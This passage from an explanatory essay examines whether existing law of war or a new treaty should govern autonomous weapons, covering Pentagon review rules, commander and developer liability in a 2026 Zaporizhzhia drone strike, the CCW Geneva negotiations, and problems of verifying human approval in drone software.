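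A simpler route would be to field the munition as semi-autonomous, without senior review, and use a later software update to add a mode that attacks without a communications link. The directive requires approval for that change, but the approval process starts only if someone requests it.

The complaint that the review is easy to avoid is stronger than the complaint that it causes delay, because the policy's text includes exemptions. No public case shows that the Pentagon has abused them. A deadline for reviewers would address much of the complaint about delay without removing any required approval. Congress could test both complaints by publishing how many weapons have entered the review, how long each review took, and how many weapons the Pentagon exempted or granted a waiver. These figures would reveal very little to an enemy about how any weapon works.

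## Whether existing law is enough

The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 on its own authority, but the law of war binds every army, including those with no policy on autonomous weapons. Governments disagree about whether that law is enough. They argue about who is responsible for a death that nobody specifically ordered, and about whether duties written for human attackers set clear limits on a weapon that picks its own target.

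### Who answers for a launch

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, holds that existing law already settles who is responsible. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who disputes this position, summarises it as saying that whoever deploys an autonomous weapon remains responsible for the consequences and for the precautions the law requires. A person chose to launch the weapon at that time, over that area and with that target profile, even if the weapon picked the vehicle. If an officer knows that a weapon can't tell buses from troop carriers and sends it over a busy road anyway, the launch itself is unlawful. A court would not have to work out why the software picked one bus rather than another.

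Critics reply that a commander is easier to blame than to convict. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires intent and knowledge, meaning that the accused meant to cause the harm or knew it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Castellanos-Jankiewicz therefore thinks a commander is unlikely to face prosecution if the weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching. Once jamming cuts the link, only what people did before launch can count against them, when they had not seen the target. The statute also makes commanders liable for crimes by their troops that they should have known about, but that rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and a drone can't commit one.

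Schmitt identifies who made the decision, but the critics ask whether that decision was a crime. Existing law often excuses deadly mistakes by people too. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but concluded that the attack was not a war crime, because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Autonomous weapons could widen this existing gap in accountability, because more deaths would follow from events that nobody foresaw and investigators would have no pilot to question.

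### Commander, state and developer in Zaporizhzhia

In July 2026, a Russian drone sent to attack propane tanks at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia exploded near a building instead and killed three people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended those deaths, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But Ukrainian investigators say the operators had also selected the station.

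Deliberately attacking a civilian object is a war crime in itself, and a petrol station is normally civilian, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that the commander wanted these three people dead. The commander could answer that the station supplied army vehicles, which might make it a lawful target. The case would then depend on whether the commander knew that the attack would cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. Blowing up propane tanks in a city endangers everyone nearby, so the attack could have killed at least as many people if the drone had worked. Civilian deaths were therefore foreseeable, even if nobody foresaw the collision with the building.

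Schmitt's argument therefore fits this case better than the critics suggest. It also has a partial precedent. In 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network, though none of the four is in custody. The judges found grounds for a case against the people who ordered the strikes without requiring that anyone had steered the missiles to impact.

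The Russian state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no court can convict an individual. Under Additional Protocol I, which Russia has joined, a state that violates the rules must pay compensation where the case demands it. This rule doesn't depend on what a commander intended, so autonomy makes little difference to it. Making Russia pay is difficult. Russia left the European human rights convention in September 2022, so the court in Strasbourg can't hear a case against it about a strike in 2026. An international register in The Hague records claims for war damage in Ukraine but doesn't pay them. A new treaty on autonomous weapons would run into the same problem.

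Developers are the hardest to hold liable. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants technology companies to be liable, and complains that the text governments have been discussing assigns them no responsibility. Under the Rome Statute, prosecutors generally have to show that a person charged with assisting a war crime meant to help it happen. That would be easier to show for whoever trained the drone to find propane tanks than for Nvidia, which made the drone's computer.

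Making developers pay for defects would be most useful when an army relies on false test results, because the commander may then have acted carefully. It fits the Zaporizhzhia case poorly, because the defect there was that the drone flew badly, and a better drone would have reached the tanks. If its developers did wrong, it was mainly in what they built it to attack.

### The experts' text

A text that defined human control could clarify what a commander has to do before launch. The CCW's group of governmental experts (GGE on LAWS) spent 30 days of formal meetings on such a text between 2024 and 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, gave that figure at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group worked on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until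 everything has reached consensus" (*Rolling text*, 2025). This allowed any delegation to reopen the whole text in the final week, and some delegations did so.

The July 2026 draft, which the ICRC urged governments to preserve, contained specific measures for putting human judgment and control into practice. It called for tests in realistic and varied surroundings. It also required that the weapon select targets predictably and reliably enough, and that people be able to trace and explain how it worked.

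The group adopted a weaker version by consensus on the night of 4 September. Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, reports that the final text still describes human control and judgment as necessary for compliance with the law and restricts weapons that cannot comply. But it no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design, development or ethics, and it covers only international humanitarian law instead of all international law. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States". Austria's delegate complained at the September meeting of "important paragraphs deleted" at the last minute by a few delegations, but did not name the delegations.

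Some of the substance of predictability may have survived. In den Bosch told the same meeting that the risk-reduction measures rest on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. The loss of traceability is more serious, because investigators need records to find out what a weapon did after its link failed.

Human Rights Watch doesn't attribute each change to a particular country, but it would be odd if the United States wanted design and development deleted. American supporters of autonomous weapons argue that people exercise much of their control at those stages. If they are right, an agreement on human control should cover them.

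### Five days in Geneva

The CCW's review conference opened on 16 November 2026 and had to decide what to do with the experts' text. By September, 70 of the convention's 128 parties wanted negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published a higher count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although Jurist describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" such negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty within a year. But the CCW works by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

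In September, Russia's delegate had said he saw no "convincing arguments" for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions", arguing that existing law fully applies and that autonomous weapons could help armies comply with it. He called human control important but added that "specific forms and methods of such control should be left up to states". In 2023, when other countries gave priority to human control, a Russian diplomat had said that "for the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different", according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

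Press accounts paraphrase the American position instead of quoting it. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, says the United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with the law of war. Semblen's *UN Geneva talks on autonomous weapons rules*, which compares news coverage, reports that Washington proposed five more years of talks towards a non-binding agreement.

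*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the bargaining. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegations had put its main parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and one sentence implied that the protocol would mainly clarify or codify existing law.

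On the last night, supporters of a treaty gave up the commitment to a protocol and accepted a mix of binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer committed anyone to a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text contained neither phrase. The conference agreed that the experts would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and that governments would decide later whether to make it binding.

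Accounts differ on who was to blame:

- The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report, describes an outcome "weakened by opposition from Russia", but adds that the United States and Israel also opposed binding rules.
- Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), again citing The Guardian, reports that diplomats accused Russia of filibustering, whereas American delegates looked for a compromise. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted a binding law.
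- Jurist attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia.
- A Swissinfo report that Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reproduces in part names the United States among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate a ban.

These accounts are mostly compatible. Several governments opposed a binding treaty, and Russia appears to have fought hardest over wording and procedure. Under a consensus rule, a government that shares Russia's aim can stay polite and let Russia object. The public accounts therefore don't show whether Washington would have accepted the two o'clock text if Russia had.

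The positions of France and Germany are less clear. In October both joined about 50 states in calling for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's earlier summary. By the start of the conference, Semblen reports, they and Britain were proposing negotiations that would leave open whether the result was binding. France and Germany may have changed their minds, or they may have understood "negotiating mandate" as a weaker commitment than campaigners did.

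### What "elaborate" commits anyone to

Campaigners called the new mandate "watered-down", while the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it "a significant step forward". Readers can judge between these views by comparing the mandate's wording with that of earlier mandates in United Nations records.

| Year of mandate | The experts' task |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
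| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The experts' task has grown slowly, from possible measures to parts of an agreement to a whole agreement. The verb in the mandate matters less than the argument over it suggests. In 2019, on a Russian proposal, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and governments adopted a binding treaty five years later. That committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, whereas the experts on autonomous weapons don't know what kind of agreement they are writing, and any party can still stop them from finishing it.

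### The case for existing law

General duties are hard to evade. A treaty on autonomous weapons needs a definition, and a government can design a weapon to fall just outside it, but the duty to avoid excessive civilian harm applies whether or not a weapon meets the definition. What the duty requires also depends on the setting, so it can allow an automatic gun on a warship in the open sea and forbid a similar gun in a crowded street. A detailed treaty might get one of these cases wrong, or describe technology that armies no longer use by the time enough states have joined.

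Supporters of existing law also fear that new limits would bind only the countries that obey them. In Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, describes a "prisoner's dilemma" in which every government would gain if all showed restraint, but each fears being the only one to do so. The attack in Zaporizhzhia gives this argument some support. If Russia attacked a civilian petrol station, it broke an existing rule, and a new rule would have protected nobody unless Russia obeyed it.

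However, general duties leave each government to judge its own weapons, often in secret. Existing law does not specify how large a search area may be or how long a commander may rely on a forecast, so careful and reckless armies can both claim to comply. Russia's position that states should choose their own forms of control would leave these decisions to each government.

### The case for a new treaty

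A treaty could replace some of these judgments with rules that people can apply without knowing what a commander was thinking. The Red Cross has proposed limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. Under that rule, if the software on the Zaporizhzhia drone recognised propane tanks and chose among them without a person, the software would by itself be strong evidence of a violation. Investigators would not have to find out who bought fuel at the station or how many deaths the commander expected, both of which could matter under existing law.

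The rule would also give developers warning before they built such a weapon, whereas disputes under present law mostly arise after people have died. It would give allies a shared standard, too. Austria's delegate warned in September of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". In den Bosch told Reuters in March, according to ThePrint, that supporters of new rules see an accountability gap because the law of war places obligations on states and people, not machines.

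That gap is a weaker argument for a treaty than it seems. Obligations on machines would be pointless because nobody can punish a drone, and the experts' March draft already stated that responsibility cannot pass to machines, as Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) noted with approval. A treaty would help more by specifying what people must do before launch. If it set a fixed limit on time or area, a commander who ignored that limit could hardly claim afterwards that the result was unforeseeable.

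Existing law is therefore enough to hold people responsible for many reckless launches, perhaps including the one in Zaporizhzhia. It is much less adequate for setting limits that an army can apply in advance and an outsider can check. A treaty that only codified existing law, as proposed in some of the Geneva wording, would do little to fix that.

### Checking whether a weapon waits for approval

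If a treaty required a person to approve every attack on a vehicle, a drone that complied and one that didn't could be the same aircraft with different software. Inspectors under nuclear treaties can count missiles and silos, but counting drones would not show which ones wait for approval.

Inspectors could examine the software on a sample of drones. If an army had removed the approval step from 5% of a large stock, inspectors who checked 20 drones at random would find at least one altered drone about 64% of the time, and those who checked 59 would do so about 95% of the time. But if the army can change the software on all its drones in an evening, a clean result is valid only for the day of the inspection. Armies would also resist showing the code to foreigners, who might learn from it how to deceive the weapon.

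A physical lock that keeps the warhead from arming until a signal arrives would be harder to alter unnoticed. Inspectors could check the lock, but not whether a person or a computer sends the signal. Records of each approval would help if someone independent kept them, because otherwise the army could write them after the attack.

Investigators have a better chance of proving a violation than compliance. The drone in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, which is strong evidence that nobody approved its final attack, but finding a working antenna would not have proved that somebody did. The drone's makers did not encrypt its code, but other developers can easily encrypt theirs. A ban on weapons that cannot receive any human order would therefore be easier to check from wreckage than a rule that a person must approve each attack, but the ban would also forbid many weapons that armies already use.

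Existing law has no inspectors either, so weak verification is not a reason to prefer it to a new treaty. A government's assurance today that its weapons are under human control is just as hard to check. Some treaties have no inspections, including the CCW's ban on blinding lasers and the 1972 convention on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly violated for years. Such treaties can still influence what law-abiding armies buy and train for, but they offer little protection against a government willing to cheat, and cheating with software would be cheaper and quicker than building a secret weapons laboratory.

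### Going through the General Assembly

Some campaigners were calling for a new process outside the CCW before the Geneva conference had ended, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). The obvious alternative is the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In October 2026 the Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to the news reports that Semblen compares. The resolution isn't binding. A treaty would require another vote to open negotiations with a fixed mandate and rules that let a majority adopt the text. Each country would then decide whether to join.

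The Assembly rescued one arms treaty this way. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is a less encouraging precedent. The Assembly convened the negotiations and 122 states voted for the text, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

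Going through the Assembly would let supporters write a stronger text, which could include a ban on weapons that target people, without bargaining away wording in late-night talks. Countries outside the CCW could also take part. According to Bot Mutiny, their exclusion from the Geneva negotiations led to a protest on the final day, when Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair. Members could also make their own companies liable for what they build, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants, without waiting for the United States or Russia.

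But the treaty would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined, and they are among the countries most likely to use these weapons. Other countries might stay out too. China told the September meeting that it supports new rules "within the Convention", and Britain called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject. Russia said discussing the subject elsewhere would be "counterproductive". Some governments that supported a protocol in Geneva may have done so partly because they knew Russia would have to accept it as well.

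Russia's neighbours have shown how much it matters whether an enemy accepts a ban. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which Russia never joined. Ukraine reportedly supported or was willing to accept a new protocol at the conference, but it would have even more reason to hesitate over a ban that its enemy ignored.

Campaigners still favour the mine treaty as a precedent. When an earlier CCW conference failed in 2021, Amnesty International UK compared the deadlock to the conditions that produced the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Governments negotiated both treaties outside the CCW and without the main military powers, and use of the weapons fell for many years, even among some countries that had not joined. Campaigners against those weapons could show photographs of mine victims and point to the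 maker's marks on a fragment. If a drone leaves no record of who chose the target, campaigners will find it much harder to show that somebody used an illegal weapon, and so to shame the government responsible.

Governments can pursue both routes at once. The experts' new mandate runs until 2028, but it doesn't stop other governments from starting negotiations in New York before then. Countries such as France, Germany and Japan would probably ask to wait for the experts. They have advanced arms industries and fight alongside the United States, so a treaty they joined could affect what American forces can buy from them and do with them. A treaty without them would mostly bind countries that neither make these weapons nor expect to use them soon.
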